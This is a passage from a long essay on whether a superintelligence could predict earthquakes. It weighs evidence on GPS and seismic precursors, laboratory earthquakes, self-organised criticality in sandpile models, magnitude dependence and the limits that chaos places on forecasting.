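The number of earthquakes needed grows slowly with the number of patterns searched, which helps the AI. If alarms are on 10% of the time, searching ten times as many patterns requires only one more earthquake, and alarms that are on for less of the time require fewer earthquakes overall. But an unrestricted search among rules that take 1,000 bits to write down would need about 303 earthquakes, because there are about 10³⁰¹ such rules. Real precursors may also be unreliable. If a precursor appears before only about half of large earthquakes, a search of a million patterns at the same alarm rate would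 need a record of about 31 earthquakes, with alarms before about 16 of them.

The time needed to observe eight earthquakes depends on whether different faults share the same pattern. If they do, earthquakes from around the world can be counted together. About 15 of magnitude 7 or more happen each year, so eight take about six months. If each fault has its own pattern, all eight must come from the same fault, which takes about two centuries at Parkfield and 1,600 years on a fault that breaks every 200 years.

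Better reasoning shortens the list of patterns worth testing. If a superintelligence worked out enough of the physics to narrow the list to 100, four earthquakes would be enough to test them. Searching through more patterns without better physics or more earthquakes only produces more false discoveries.

The same arithmetic applies to published precursors. Suppose researchers look back at five earthquakes and find the same warning sign before all of them. If alarms are on 10% of the time, a pattern unrelated to earthquakes would match all five by chance once in 100,000 tries. That result would be impressive if the researchers had fixed their method in advance, but much less so if they chose among many definitions of the signal after seeing the data.

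### What anyone can measure at depth

Large earthquakes usually start many kilometres underground. A scientific borehole near Parkfield crossed the San Andreas fault at a depth of about 3 kilometres, but the 2004 earthquake there started at about 8 kilometres. The deepest borehole ever drilled, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, reached about 12 kilometres. A borehole also samples a fault at only one point, and stress and friction vary along the fault.

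Small earthquakes provide some indirect information about stress on faults. Laboratory work suggests that the *b*-value in the Gutenberg-Richter law falls as stress rises, so an unusually high share of larger earthquakes may mark a highly stressed patch. Magnitude 7 earthquakes are 1,000 times rarer than magnitude 4 ones if *b* is 1, but only about 90 times rarer if *b* is 0.65.

This method recently had a success in Japan. *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026) reports that an earlier study had used *b*-values to mark the area where the magnitude 7.1 Kumamoto earthquake later started. The values around the starting point were between 0.6 and 0.8. A low-*b* zone had also surrounded the starting points of the three largest earthquakes of the 2016 sequence nearby. But the values near the 2026 starting point were low from 2019 until the earthquake,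 so they gave a good idea of where it might start but very little idea of when.

If a fault slips slowly before an earthquake, the ground above it should move slightly. Far from the slip, this movement shrinks with the square of the distance, so a station twice as far away records a quarter of the movement. Quentin Bletery, a geophysicist at Côte d'Azur University, estimates in *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen* that existing equipment would have to be about 50 times more sensitive to detect a precursor to a single earthquake.

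### Averaging 3,026 GPS records

In 2023 Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet averaged 3,026 records to try to make up for weak signals. If every station's noise were independent, this would reduce the noise about 55-fold, close to the improvement that Bletery says a single earthquake would require.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, describe their method and answer their critics. They took GPS positions recorded every five minutes during the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, from stations within 500 kilometres. For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had already started slipping where the earthquake later began, and measured how closely the real movement matched. They then added up the results for all stations, giving more weight to stations with less noisy data and to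 those where slip would have moved the ground more.

The sum varied irregularly for about 46 hours, then rose in the last two. After smoothing, its final value was 1.82 times the highest value in the preceding 46 hours. Of 100,000 sets of records from random times, 0.3% had a ratio at least this high, and 0.03% also had as long a steady rise at the end. If slow slip caused the signal, the slip would on average be equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

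Owen (2023) reports in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that two other scientists, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, repeated the analysis after removing the noise common to most stations in each network, and the signal disappeared. Errors in satellite orbits, for example, can make all the stations in a region seem to move together, and averaging does not remove this kind of noise. Bletery and Nocquet had 355 stations for the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. Averaging across them would reduce independent noise 19-fold. But if all the stations shared even a tenth of the noise variance, averaging would reduce the noise only about threefold, and adding stations would hardly help.

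Shared noise can also make real slow slip look larger than it is. *Seismic swarms unveil the mechanisms driving shallow slow slip dynamics* (2024) describes a 2023 slow-slip event in northern Chile that coincided with a strong shift at 13 distant stations. If the researchers had not corrected for the shift, they would have overestimated the slip.

Bletery and Nocquet tested the 31 earthquakes that had enough distant stations and confirmed that the signal vanishes when they remove the shared noise. The shared noise alone produced a similar rise. But when they added artificial slow slip to real noise, they found that the same correction could erase it. This partly answers the objection, since the correction could also have erased a real signal. It isn't strong evidence that this happened, because the result depended on which stretch of noise they used, and the correction generally made the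 artificial slip easier to see.

Bletery and Nocquet's better evidence comes from varying the assumed place and direction of the slip. The ratio was highest when they assumed the slip was at the earthquakes' true starting points, and fell when they moved the assumed slip 50 kilometres or more away. It was also high only when the assumed direction was within about 30 degrees of the real one. There is no obvious reason why noise would match either the place or the direction. However, when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations for each earthquake, which should destroy a real signal, the ratio still reached its original level in 6.5% of trials, or 8% without Tohoku. They accept that shared noise may account for a significant part of the signal. In their abstract, they put the chance that shared noise produced the signal at well below 1%, which fits the tests on random times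 but not the shuffling test.

The 90 earthquakes in the sample also count for only about as much as 12 equally weighted ones. A 2010 earthquake in Baja California carries about 20% of the total weight, and the three most heavily weighted earthquakes together carry about 40%. The signal is much weaker without those three, although Bletery and Nocquet reasonably point out that these are the best-recorded earthquakes, where a real precursor would be easiest to see.

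They also withdrew their claim that an oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake was a possible precursor. When they extended the analysis to 109 earthquakes and 5,015 stations, the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1, but the sum fell in the final minutes, so the long steady rise largely disappeared. The result therefore depends partly on how one measures it, which raises the problem of searching among many patterns again.

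### A precursor that passed the tests and vanished

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the same method to the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Türkiye in 2023, using 24 nearby stations. They found what looked like an even better precursor, with a ratio of 3.67. None of 192 imaginary earthquakes at other times came close to that ratio. The signal was strongest at the true starting point and remained after they removed shared noise. If the signal had been real, the slip would have been equivalent to a magnitude 7.0 earthquake.

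The signal came from the way the researchers had processed the data. GPS analysts often process each day separately, and the estimates of satellite orbits and clocks for one day don't exactly match the next day's at midnight. The earthquake struck at 01:17 universal time, so midnight fell within the two hours before it, and the data from the two most heavily weighted stations jumped at that point. When Wang and colleagues processed the whole period continuously, the signal disappeared.

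This does not explain all of Bletery and Nocquet's result, because only about one earthquake in twelve would by chance fall within two hours after midnight. But it shows that a signal can closely match the time and place of an earthquake and still be an artefact. A superintelligence would probably have found the error quickly. It could also reprocess every GPS record from the original satellite data and model the noise much better than anyone has so far. But the existing stations may not have recorded enough to settle the question. If the signal is as strong as Bletery and Nocquet think, a few more decades of data would probably be enough at the current rate of large earthquakes.

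### Small earthquakes before large ones

Other researchers look for precursors in small earthquakes. The evidence for these precursors is stronger, but only for some large earthquakes. In *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) studied what happened before five large earthquakes. They grouped small earthquakes that were close in time, space and magnitude into families, and described each family with about 100 measurements, such as its *b*-value, how tightly it clustered and how much it deformed the rock. The k-means algorithm then sorted the families into categories without using the time of the large earthquake.

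A distinctive category of earthquake family preceded three of the five earthquakes, appearing mainly in the eight months before the Kahramanmaraş earthquake, the three months before the L'Aquila earthquake and the two weeks before the magnitude 8.1 Iquique earthquake in Chile in 2014. These families were more concentrated in space and time than earlier ones and released more strain.

The method found no such phase before the 2016 Amatrice earthquake in Italy or the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan. At Noto, the most extreme category consisted of aftershocks of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 2023. Activity then returned to the least extreme category, which would have reassured anyone using the method, and stayed there until the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 1 January 2024.

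Karimpouli and colleagues also ran the method forward in time, fitting it to the early years of each record and checking whether later families needed a new category. For Kahramanmaraş, the change appeared in mid-2022, about half a year before the earthquake. This is a more demanding test, but they had chosen the first three earthquakes because earlier studies had already found unusual activity before them. They had also compared several sorting algorithms on the Kahramanmaraş data, and k-means was one of two whose categories matched the area's known history. Five earthquakes are too few to show how often the same warning would appear without a large earthquake following. Small families in the Kahramanmaraş and L'Aquila warning categories had appeared years earlier.

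Martínez-Garzón says in GFZ's *Hidden seismicity patterns before large earthquakes uncovered* that "some faults may fail without obvious seismic warning signs". Such faults are hard to distinguish from those whose warning signs the instruments missed. Other researchers, using a more complete catalogue, did find that activity gradually concentrated at the edges of the fault before the Amatrice earthquake. Better detection may therefore reveal precursors that now seem absent, though not necessarily every time.

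### Why laboratory earthquakes are easier

Researchers can make earthquakes in the laboratory as often as they like by pressing rock surfaces together and pushing until the surfaces slip. Sensors record acoustic emissions, the sounds of tiny cracks and slips along the surface. In experiments a few centimetres across, machine learning has predicted the time to the next slip quite accurately.

In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes in a Meter-scale Rock-friction Experiment*, Norisugi, Kaneko and Rouet-Leduc extended this to a fault about a metre long. Their model uses a catalogue of small events, grouped in order, rather than continuous sound. It learns to relate each group to the time left before the main slip. The most useful signs were that events grew larger and came closer together. They tested the approach first on a simulated fault, then on the real rock.

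*Machine Learning and Deep Learning Predicts Meter-Scale Laboratory Earthquakes* (2025) reports accurate predictions from tens of seconds down to milliseconds before the main slip, which it equates with decades down to weeks for a large natural earthquake. Simulations of the experiment showed that the model was indirectly tracking stress on the parts of the fault that were already creeping. These local changes were more informative than the average stress across the fault, according to Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?*. This suggests that a rough average of stress from a few boreholes would miss the useful information on a natural fault.

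The laboratory success shows that the failure of some faults can be predicted, given enough examples and close enough sensors. Researchers have neither for natural faults. Borate, Rivière and colleagues (2023), in *Using a physics-informed neural network and fault zone acoustic monitoring*, point out that the data used to train laboratory models correspond to centuries of movement on a real fault, and nobody has recorded small earthquakes on any fault for that long.

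Warning signs may also be weaker on natural faults than in the laboratory. Laboratory predictions depend on small events before the main slip, and *Acoustic Energy Release During the Laboratory Seismic Cycle* argues that the predictions should get worse where such events are rare. Some laboratory failures have no recognisable foreshocks, according to *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026), which calls scaling laboratory results up to natural earthquakes the biggest problem. In *A laboratory perspective on accelerating preparatory processes before earthquakes*, Goebel, Schuster and colleagues (2024) found signs that higher stress and smoother faults may shorten the foreshock period considerably. They expect long foreshock sequences mainly on young, shallow faults. A large, mature fault that has worn smooth may therefore give much less warning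 than a rough laboratory sample.

Foreshocks may help set the time of the main earthquake as well as signal its approach. In experiments reported in *Foreshock-induced slip transients set mainshock nucleation timing* (Fryer, Garagash and colleagues, 2026), an initial foreshock sent a burst of slip through the fault and changed how the main rupture began. If natural faults work the same way, predicting the main earthquake well in advance would require predicting the foreshock. Fryer and colleagues consider the role of foreshocks in nature unclear.

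### What a superintelligence could do without waiting

The quickest gains would come from old recordings. Machine learning has already lowered the smallest detectable magnitude by up to one unit in many areas, and lowering it by a full unit reveals about ten times as many earthquakes. A superintelligence could search every surviving recording this way, including those on paper, and find faint signals that people had missed. It could not recover earthquakes too weak for any sensor to register. It also would not add large earthquakes from the modern era, because people already know about all of them.

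Pooling records from different faults would help with that shortage, and some laboratory evidence supports this. *Generalizable deep learning models for predicting laboratory earthquakes* (2025) reports that models trained on one experimental fault could predict laboratory earthquakes on another after a little further training. In nature, though, Karimpouli and colleagues found that the most informative measurements differed from one earthquake to the next. A superintelligence might work out which faults are alike and how to correct for their differences. It would then have dozens or hundreds of comparable earthquakes to study, instead of the one or two recorded on a single fault.

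Simulations can supply as many large earthquakes as researchers need. Norisugi and colleagues predicted the time to the next large earthquake on a simulated fault, from decades to minutes ahead, but they had specified the friction at every point of that fault. If real friction follows a different law, or varies in ways that nobody has measured, a model trained on simulations will learn to predict a fault that behaves differently from the real one. Simulations are most useful for working out which precursors are physically plausible and where to look for them, which reduces the number of patterns to test.

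A superintelligence could also design better instruments and decide where to put them. The geophysicist Paul Segall told Owen that detecting precursors will be hard, if not impossible, without precise instruments very near where the earthquake will start. Many of the largest earthquakes start under the sea, where there are almost no continuous GPS stations. Strainmeters, which measure tiny deformations of rock, could check GPS results on land and extend the measurements to the sea floor. Cheap, durable sensors in thousands of deep boreholes would be an enormous improvement, but would still sample only scattered points on each fault.

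After installing the sensors, the superintelligence would still have to wait for earthquakes, but it could shorten the wait by covering more faults. If each stretch of fault breaks about every 200 years, sensors on 100 stretches would record eight large earthquakes in about 16 years. Sensors on 1,000 stretches would record eight in less than two years. A sufficiently well-funded and determined effort could therefore find out within a few years whether there is a precursor that appears hours or weeks before an earthquake and works the same way on most faults.

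Studies of the Iquique earthquake suggest that the plate boundary weakened over several years before it ruptured, and slow precursors on some faults may develop over decades. A sensor installed today will record only the last part of a change that began 30 years ago. A superintelligence could try to reconstruct the whole process from short records of many faults at different stages, as astronomers do with stars. This works only if the faults develop in similar ways, and checking that would require following at least some of them for decades.

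## Criticality and whether an earthquake's size is settled when it starts

The search for precursors assumes that a fault about to produce a large earthquake differs from one about to produce a small one. Since the late 1980s, some physicists and seismologists have doubted this. *Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity* (2008) sums up their view as "large earthquakes are small earthquakes that did not stop". If they are right, a superintelligence with excellent sensors might learn to predict when and where ruptures start, but it couldn't tell which would become large earthquakes. They base this view on self-organised criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems to settle into a state where a small disturbance can grow to any size.

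### The sandpile model

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced self-organized criticality in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. As Turcotte (1999) describes it in *Self-organized criticality*, the pile is a square grid of boxes, and at each step one grain falls into a randomly chosen box. A box that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. If a neighbour then has four grains, it topples too, and the avalanche continues until every box has three grains or fewer. Boxes at the edge have fewer neighbours, so some of their grains fall off the grid when they topple.

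The table shows an avalanche on a grid of nine boxes. Each number is the count of grains in one box.

| Row | Before | A grain lands in the centre | The centre topples | The top middle box topples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | 1 4 2 | 2 0 3 |
| Middle | 2 3 2 | 2 4 2 | 3 0 3 | 3 1 3 |
| Bottom | 3 2 3 | 3 2 3 | 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 |

The avalanche stops after two topplings, with one grain lost over the edge. Now suppose the top right box had started with three grains instead of two, and the new grain again lands in the centre. The centre and the top middle box topple as before, but the top right box now reaches four grains and topples as well. The avalanche then runs clockwise around the edge and back to the centre, which topples a second time. It ends after nine topplings, with ten grains lost.

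An empty grid fills up until it loses as many grains, on average, as it gains. It then stays near that level without anyone adjusting it, which is why the criticality is "self-organised". In this state the avalanches follow a power law:

N ∝ A⁻ᵃ

Here N is the number of avalanches in which exactly A boxes topple, and the exponent *a* is close to 1. Avalanches of 100 boxes are therefore about a tenth as common as avalanches of 10 boxes. The same pattern holds in larger simulations for avalanches of every size from a single box to the whole grid, so avalanches have no typical size.

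Earthquakes resemble the model only approximately. The plates load the crust slowly, a patch of fault that slips passes stress to its neighbours, and the Gutenberg-Richter law becomes a power law when we express size as area or energy instead of magnitude. But Turcotte gives an exponent of about 2 for the areas of earthquakes, compared with about 1 for the model. Experiments with real sand have produced power laws in some cases and not in others, and self-organised criticality still has no rigorous definition.

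### The argument from criticality

In 1997 Geller, Jackson and colleagues, in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, used this picture to argue against earthquake prediction in general. Their argument has four premises:

1. Large earthquakes are predictable only if they are unusual events that result from specific physical states.
2. The Earth is in a state of self-organised criticality, in which any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one.
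3. Whether it grows depends on a great many fine details of conditions throughout a large volume of rock, and not only close to the fault.
4. Nobody is likely to be able to know all these details accurately enough.

They concluded that individual earthquakes are probably inherently unpredictable. Their main evidence for the second premise was that earthquake sizes follow the same law at every scale except the very largest.

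Geller was asking for predictions good enough to justify an evacuation. In an opinion piece that the Seismological Society of America (1997) reprinted, his rough guess was that a useful prediction would need a 50% chance of being right to within one day, about 50 kilometres and half a unit of magnitude.

Unlike the first three premises, which are about the Earth, the fourth is about the observer. If the fine details exist and determine the outcome, an earthquake is unpredictable only to someone who can't measure them. Geller and colleagues wrote that it makes no practical difference whether prediction is impossible or just extremely difficult. That was reasonable advice for a government deciding what research to fund in 1997, but the difference is crucial for a superintelligence. Geller was more careful in a 2022 interview for the Caltech Heritage Project, *Robert J. Geller (BS '73, PhD '77),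 Seismologist*. He still expected that earthquakes would never be predictable enough to justify alarms, but he called this speculation about how science will develop.

### Replies from seismologists

Wyss (1997), in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, rejected the second premise. He argued that earthquakes could occur at random only if rock were close to failure everywhere and at all times, and each earthquake released only a tiny part of the stored energy. Measurements suggest otherwise. Around Kalapana in Hawaii, strain built up for decades before a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 1975, which released about as much strain as had accumulated. A large earthquake cannot happen where no strain has built up, even if earthquake sizes elsewhere follow a power law.

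Wyss added that 10% to 30% of large earthquakes have foreshocks days to months beforehand, which he took as a sign that some process prepares the main rupture. Geller and colleagues replied that seismologists can recognise foreshocks only in hindsight. Later work with the ETAS model mostly supports Geller's group, and Zhuang and Sornette conclude that ordinary clustering explains most foreshocks.

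Geller and colleagues also defended the claim that much of the crust is close to failure. The 1992 Landers earthquake in California, for example, triggered others more than 1,000 kilometres away. Their claim is compatible with Wyss's point about strain, because a region can contain many small patches about to slip without having enough stored stress, over a wide enough area, to sustain a large rupture.

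Their reply relied less on the sandpile than their original article did. They compared earthquakes to car accidents. Speeding often comes before an accident, but few cases of speeding lead to one. Even after a crash has begun, its severity depends on how the drivers, cars and other objects interact. Similarly, they argued, the growth of a rupture depends on interference between strong stress waves in very uneven rock. This could be true even if the crust is not in a critical state.

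Sykes, Shaw and Scholz (1999), in *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction*, accepted that the crust is critical on the scale of continents or the whole globe, but found this uninteresting. They argued that a large earthquake reduces the stress around an individual fault below the critical level, where it stays until the last part of the earthquake cycle. The return of criticality would then be a long-term precursor, because it would mean that another large earthquake had become possible. They thought that long-term predictions might work for very active faults, but that predicting more than one large earthquake ahead might be impossible, since much of the nonlinear behaviour occurs during or close to the large earthquakes.

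The same year, *Nature* held a seven-week online debate on whether reliably predicting individual earthquakes was a realistic scientific goal. Buchanan (2001), in *Is earthquake prediction just literature?*, reports that one contributor called such prediction "the alchemy of our times". Others thought it was too early to call earthquakes inherently unpredictable when seismologists had so few observations and did not understand how ruptures begin. Several took a middle position, pointing out that earthquakes are neither regular nor completely random, and wanted to find out how far they could be predicted. Research since then, including the prospective tests of forecasts in California and elsewhere, has mostly taken this middle position.

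### What an observer could learn from a critical system

A sandpile topples deterministically, so someone who can see every grain and knows where the next will land can work out the whole avalanche in advance. Criticality therefore does not make the avalanche impossible to predict, though on a large grid the prediction may take a great deal of computing. *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* (2019) treats this prediction as a formal problem in computational complexity.

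The only random element is where the next grain lands. *Predictability*, a review of complex systems, gives the entropy of this choice as the logarithm of the number of boxes, which is about 2.2 nats for nine boxes. An observer who can't predict where the grain will land can still work out what would happen in each box. On the first grid above, a new grain would cause no toppling in five boxes, one toppling in two, and two topplings in the other two, so no larger avalanche is possible. On the second grid, which has one extra grain in the corner, three of the nine boxes would set off an avalanche that topples eight boxes. The chance of an avalanche that large has risen from zero to one in three, and the observer knows this before the grain falls.

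The claim that any small avalanche may grow into a large one is true only for someone who doesn't know the grid. Someone who does can tell the few dangerous grains from the many harmless ones. Criticality makes the forecast depend on fine detail, as Geller and colleagues say in their third premise, but it does not by itself make forecasting impossible. An observer who knew only the total number of grains, 21 on one grid and 22 on the other, would have little idea that the second was much more dangerous.

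Faults may even be easier to predict in one respect, because the plates load them steadily instead of adding stress at random places. Turcotte describes a closer model of a fault, in which a moving plate drags a set of blocks connected by springs across a rough surface. The model has no random element, and its smaller slips also follow a power law.

The harder problem is that nobody can observe a fault as completely as they can a computer model. Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, tested an intermediate case, a real pile of steel beads. They dropped the four-millimetre beads one at a time between two glass plates and photographed the pile after each drop. The pile held about 3,300 beads on average, and the experiment ran for more than 55,000 drops. The number of beads that moved after each drop followed a power law over most of its range.

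Large avalanches, in which more than 100 beads moved, occurred about once every 26 drops, at apparently random times. Smaller avalanches beforehand did not help predict them, but the arrangement of the beads helped somewhat, because on average it became steadily more disordered over the 50 or so drops before a large avalanche. Ramos and colleagues switched on an alarm whenever the pile was more disordered than it had been 50 drops earlier. The alarm was on 51% of the time and caught 62% of the large avalanches. When they added a short alarm after each large avalanche and adjusted the method so that alarms covered 50% of the time, the alarms caught 65%.

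This is direct evidence that events whose sizes follow a power law can be partly predictable. The improvement over chance is small, though, and they seem to have chosen the 50-drop comparison using the same data they tested it on. Their alarm reduced thousands of bead positions to a single average. A superintelligence could use all the positions and would probably do much better. But the photographs, though they showed every bead, did not show the forces between the beads, which partly determine when a bead slips.

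How much a rough measurement helps depends on the system. *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (Shah, 2025) compares two kinds of alarm for a sandpile in which grains move only downwards. One turns off for a while after each large avalanche, because the avalanche has removed many of the grains, and then stays on until the next. This alarm gives a real advantage to an observer who watches only one part of the pile, however large the pile is. The advantage almost disappears when the observer watches a whole wide pile, because unrelated avalanches in other parts hide the pattern. This fits the argument of Sykes and colleagues that little can be inferred about a single fault from criticality on the scale of a continent.

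The other alarm, which depends on how many grains the pile contains, helps in small piles, but its advantage shrinks as the pile grows and disappears in the limit of infinite size. In earlier simulations that Shah cites, the share of boxes close to toppling gave good warning of very large avalanches in one model, even in large piles, but this did not seem to work in the original model of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld. Avalanches on hierarchical grids can also have clear precursors, according to *Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity*. All these systems are critical, so we cannot infer from the power law for earthquakes how detailed our measurements of a fault would have to be.

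### Whether the first waves reveal the final size

If magnitudes are independent of earlier earthquakes, as ETAS assumes, and *b* is 1, then an earthquake above magnitude 3 always has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding magnitude 7. A superintelligence that could predict the exact time and place of every earthquake above magnitude 3, but not its size, would make roughly 150,000 correct predictions a year. Only about 15 of them would be of earthquakes above magnitude 7, and it would not be feasible to evacuate a city for each of the others.

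An earthquake's size might become clear once the rupture has started. In 2005 Erik Olson and Richard Allen argued in *Nature* that the frequencies of the seismic waves in the first few seconds are related to the final magnitude, even when the rupture lasts much longer. If so, large earthquakes start differently from small ones.

More recent evidence points the other way. In 2019 Satoshi Ide reported, also in *Nature*, that large and small earthquakes in the Japan Trench often begin with nearly identical waves. *Unraveling the Cascading Rupture of Northern California Earthquakes* describes a later search for the same pattern in about 75,000 earthquake records from 24 years. The researchers compared earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more with ones of magnitude 3 or less that started within 100 metres of them. They found 125 pairs with extremely similar first waves and another 1,939 with very similar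 ones. On faults with a simple shape, 44 of 55 larger earthquakes had a small counterpart with a strikingly similar start, sometimes up to 24 years apart. Such matches were rare on complex faults.

If two earthquakes start at almost the same place with almost the same waves, then nearly the same patch of fault probably broke in much the same way. If one rupture then stopped and the other continued, the cause of the difference was probably elsewhere on the fault. Similarly, in both sandpile grids the grain lands in the centre and the same two boxes topple first, but one avalanche ends there and the other spreads across the grid. An observer could not tell the two avalanches apart from their start alone, but could predict both outcomes by looking at the rest of each grid.

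The Californian results are therefore evidence against being able to read the final size from the first waves, but they don't show that the size is undetermined when the rupture starts. They also mostly concern moderate earthquakes, since "large" in this study means only magnitude 4 or more. The researchers think the shape of a fault can be used to estimate how likely a small rupture is to grow. A superintelligence could make this estimate for every mapped fault without waiting for new earthquakes, but the resulting probabilities wouldn't give the size of any particular earthquake.

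Even if the first waves did reveal an earthquake's final size, that information would come only after the earthquake had begun. Ruptures typically spread at around 3 kilometres a second, so one 300 kilometres long lasts about 100 seconds. Recognising it as a great earthquake after five seconds would give distant cities a better warning.

### Whether earlier earthquakes reveal the size of the next

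Information about an earthquake's size could also come from the catalogue of past earthquakes. *Earthquake magnitudes depend on seismic history* tests this with MAGNET, a neural network that takes the catalogue and the exact time and place of the next earthquake, and gives a probability for each possible magnitude. Because the time and place are given, any advantage MAGNET has over the Gutenberg-Richter law must come from predicting the size.

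The average gain of about 0.07 bits means that MAGNET typically gave the true magnitude only about 5% more probability than the Gutenberg-Richter law did. The gain was much larger for some large earthquakes. For the 2019 main shock at Ridgecrest, California, it was 3.7 bits, which means MAGNET gave the true magnitude about 13 times as much probability. If the chance of exceeding magnitude 7 rose by the same factor, it would go from one in 10,000 to about one in 770. That would be an impressive improvement but still far from a prediction, and it would apply only if someone already knew when and where the earthquake would start. MAGNET also performed poorly for a short time after the Ridgecrest main shock, and it consistently did worse than the Gutenberg-Richter law on earthquakes above about magnitude 7 in Japan after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

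The main reason to doubt even the small average gain is that catalogues omit many small aftershocks. In the minutes and hours after a large earthquake, its waves and those of its biggest aftershocks hide the smaller ones. Suppose a catalogue normally includes every earthquake above magnitude 2, so that one in ten of them exceeds magnitude 3. If seismologists miss everything below magnitude 3 for an hour after a large earthquake, every earthquake they record in that hour will exceed magnitude 3. A neural network trained on this catalogue could learn that earthquakes are bigger after a large one, although the true proportion of bigger earthquakes has not changed.

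The MAGNET researchers tried to remove this effect by estimating, for each moment, the smallest magnitude that the network of seismometers could reliably detect. They scored MAGNET only on earthquakes above that threshold and adjusted its probabilities accordingly. It still beat all the simpler models in southern California and Japan, and all but one in New Zealand, where a version of the Gutenberg-Richter law that varied from place to place did slightly better. The correction works only if the estimated threshold is right, which is hardest to ensure just after a large earthquake.

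Other researchers have found no such effect. Zhuang and Sornette report that Taroni (2024) treated missing aftershocks more cautiously and found no statistically significant correlation between each magnitude in a catalogue and the next. Zhan and colleagues (2026) used neural networks, as the MAGNET researchers did, and first checked on artificial catalogues that their method could distinguish a real dependence from one caused by missing earthquakes. They then found no significant dependence in several high-quality Californian catalogues.

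These negative results do not rule out every kind of dependence. An aftershock's magnitude could depend on that of the earthquake that triggered it, which is often not the one just before it in the catalogue, so Taroni's test could miss the connection. Petrillo and Zhuang (2023) tested for this in the 2016 sequence around Amatrice and Norcia in Italy, and found a correlation only when they included earthquakes too small for the catalogue to record reliably. Lippiello and colleagues (2024) looked only at earthquakes larger than the one before, and found a significant correlation in California. Missing small aftershocks should affect this method less.

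Zhuang and Sornette disagree about whether one of the earlier positive studies dealt with missing aftershocks carefully enough, but they agree that a strong and practically useful dependence is unlikely and that a subtle one remains possible. That seems right, because a strong effect should have shown up clearly in all these tests. A superintelligence could help settle this by finding more of the missing aftershocks in the original recordings. It could also look beyond catalogues to direct measurements of the stress on the surrounding fault, which none of these tests used. The Californian comparison of first waves suggests that the missing information may be in that stress.

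### Great earthquakes as outliers

The sandpile argument assumes that large earthquakes grow in the same way as small ones. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) points out that this is an inference from large and small earthquakes following approximately the same power law. Sornette and his collaborators have proposed that some great earthquakes, which they call dragon-kings, are exceptions. In their view, a process that does not operate in smaller earthquakes amplifies these ruptures and spreads them beyond individual fault segments. Such earthquakes would then be more frequent, or larger, than the Gutenberg-Richter law implies.

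Dragon-kings differ from the older idea of characteristic earthquakes, in which each fault segment repeatedly produces large earthquakes of about the same size. Dragon-kings need not recur regularly or stay within one segment. The older idea has lost support, partly because the prediction at Parkfield failed.

If great earthquakes do have their own mechanism, the first premise of Geller and colleagues supports prediction, since large earthquakes would be unusual events that result from specific physical states. Simulations suggest how this could happen, because a simulated rupture stops by itself under some conditions of stress and friction and runs away under others. If real faults behave like this, a superintelligence might need to know only whether a fault had reached the runaway condition, not the state of every small patch.

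The evidence from real earthquakes is still weak. Zhuang and Sornette describe the results for the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes as suggestive but not definitive, and Sornette helped develop the theory they are assessing. Researchers can easily mistake an ordinary large earthquake for an outlier. Suppose a cluster contains 500 earthquakes above magnitude 3. With *b* equal to 1, the expected number above magnitude 7 is 0.05, so a main shock of that size looks surprising. But among 20 such clusters, about one should contain an earthquake above magnitude 7 by chance. A researcher who studies a cluster because it produced a famous disaster has selected the exceptional case.

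A fair test has to define clusters by a fixed rule, include those without a great earthquake, and count all the outliers. Sornette and his collaborators have begun to develop such methods, using automatic clustering and statistical tests for outliers. These methods could show that dragon-kings exist, but predicting them would also require a sign that distinguishes them in advance. Forecasts based on that sign would have to beat ETAS in a prospective test. Great earthquakes are so rare that even with a very good theory, a convincing test could take a decade or more.

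## Chaos, measurement precision and the cost of simulation

An observer can know a sandpile exactly, because the grains come in whole numbers. The stress on a fault varies continuously, so even the best instrument measures it with some error. In many systems a small error at the start causes only a small error in the forecast, but in a chaotic system the error grows exponentially and eventually makes the forecast useless.

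A chaotic system need not contain anything random. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) gives the example of a convection model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The model has only three equations, all deterministic, but nobody can forecast its behavior far ahead from an approximate starting state.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster's initial error is δ. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is about

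δ(t) = δ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast fails when δ e^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If a system's Lyapunov exponent λ is 1 per day, errors grow 2.7-fold every day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1% and can tolerate 50% can forecast ln(50)/λ, or 3.9 days, ahead. Instruments ten times as precise extend this horizon to 6.2 days, and another tenfold gain extends it to 8.5 days. Each tenfold gain adds ln(10)/λ, or 2.3 days. Doubling the original horizon requires instruments 50 times as precise, and doubling it again requires a further 2,500-fold improvement.

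A superintelligence could reduce the initial error, δ, by inferring more from the same readings. It could also correct mistakes in the model, which otherwise add new errors throughout the forecast, and use more computing power to reduce rounding errors. But λ, the rate at which small errors grow, is a property of the system that more intelligence can't change. Heninger and Johnson therefore conclude that reducing the initial error extends the forecast only logarithmically.

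### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. A ball moves without friction between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm.

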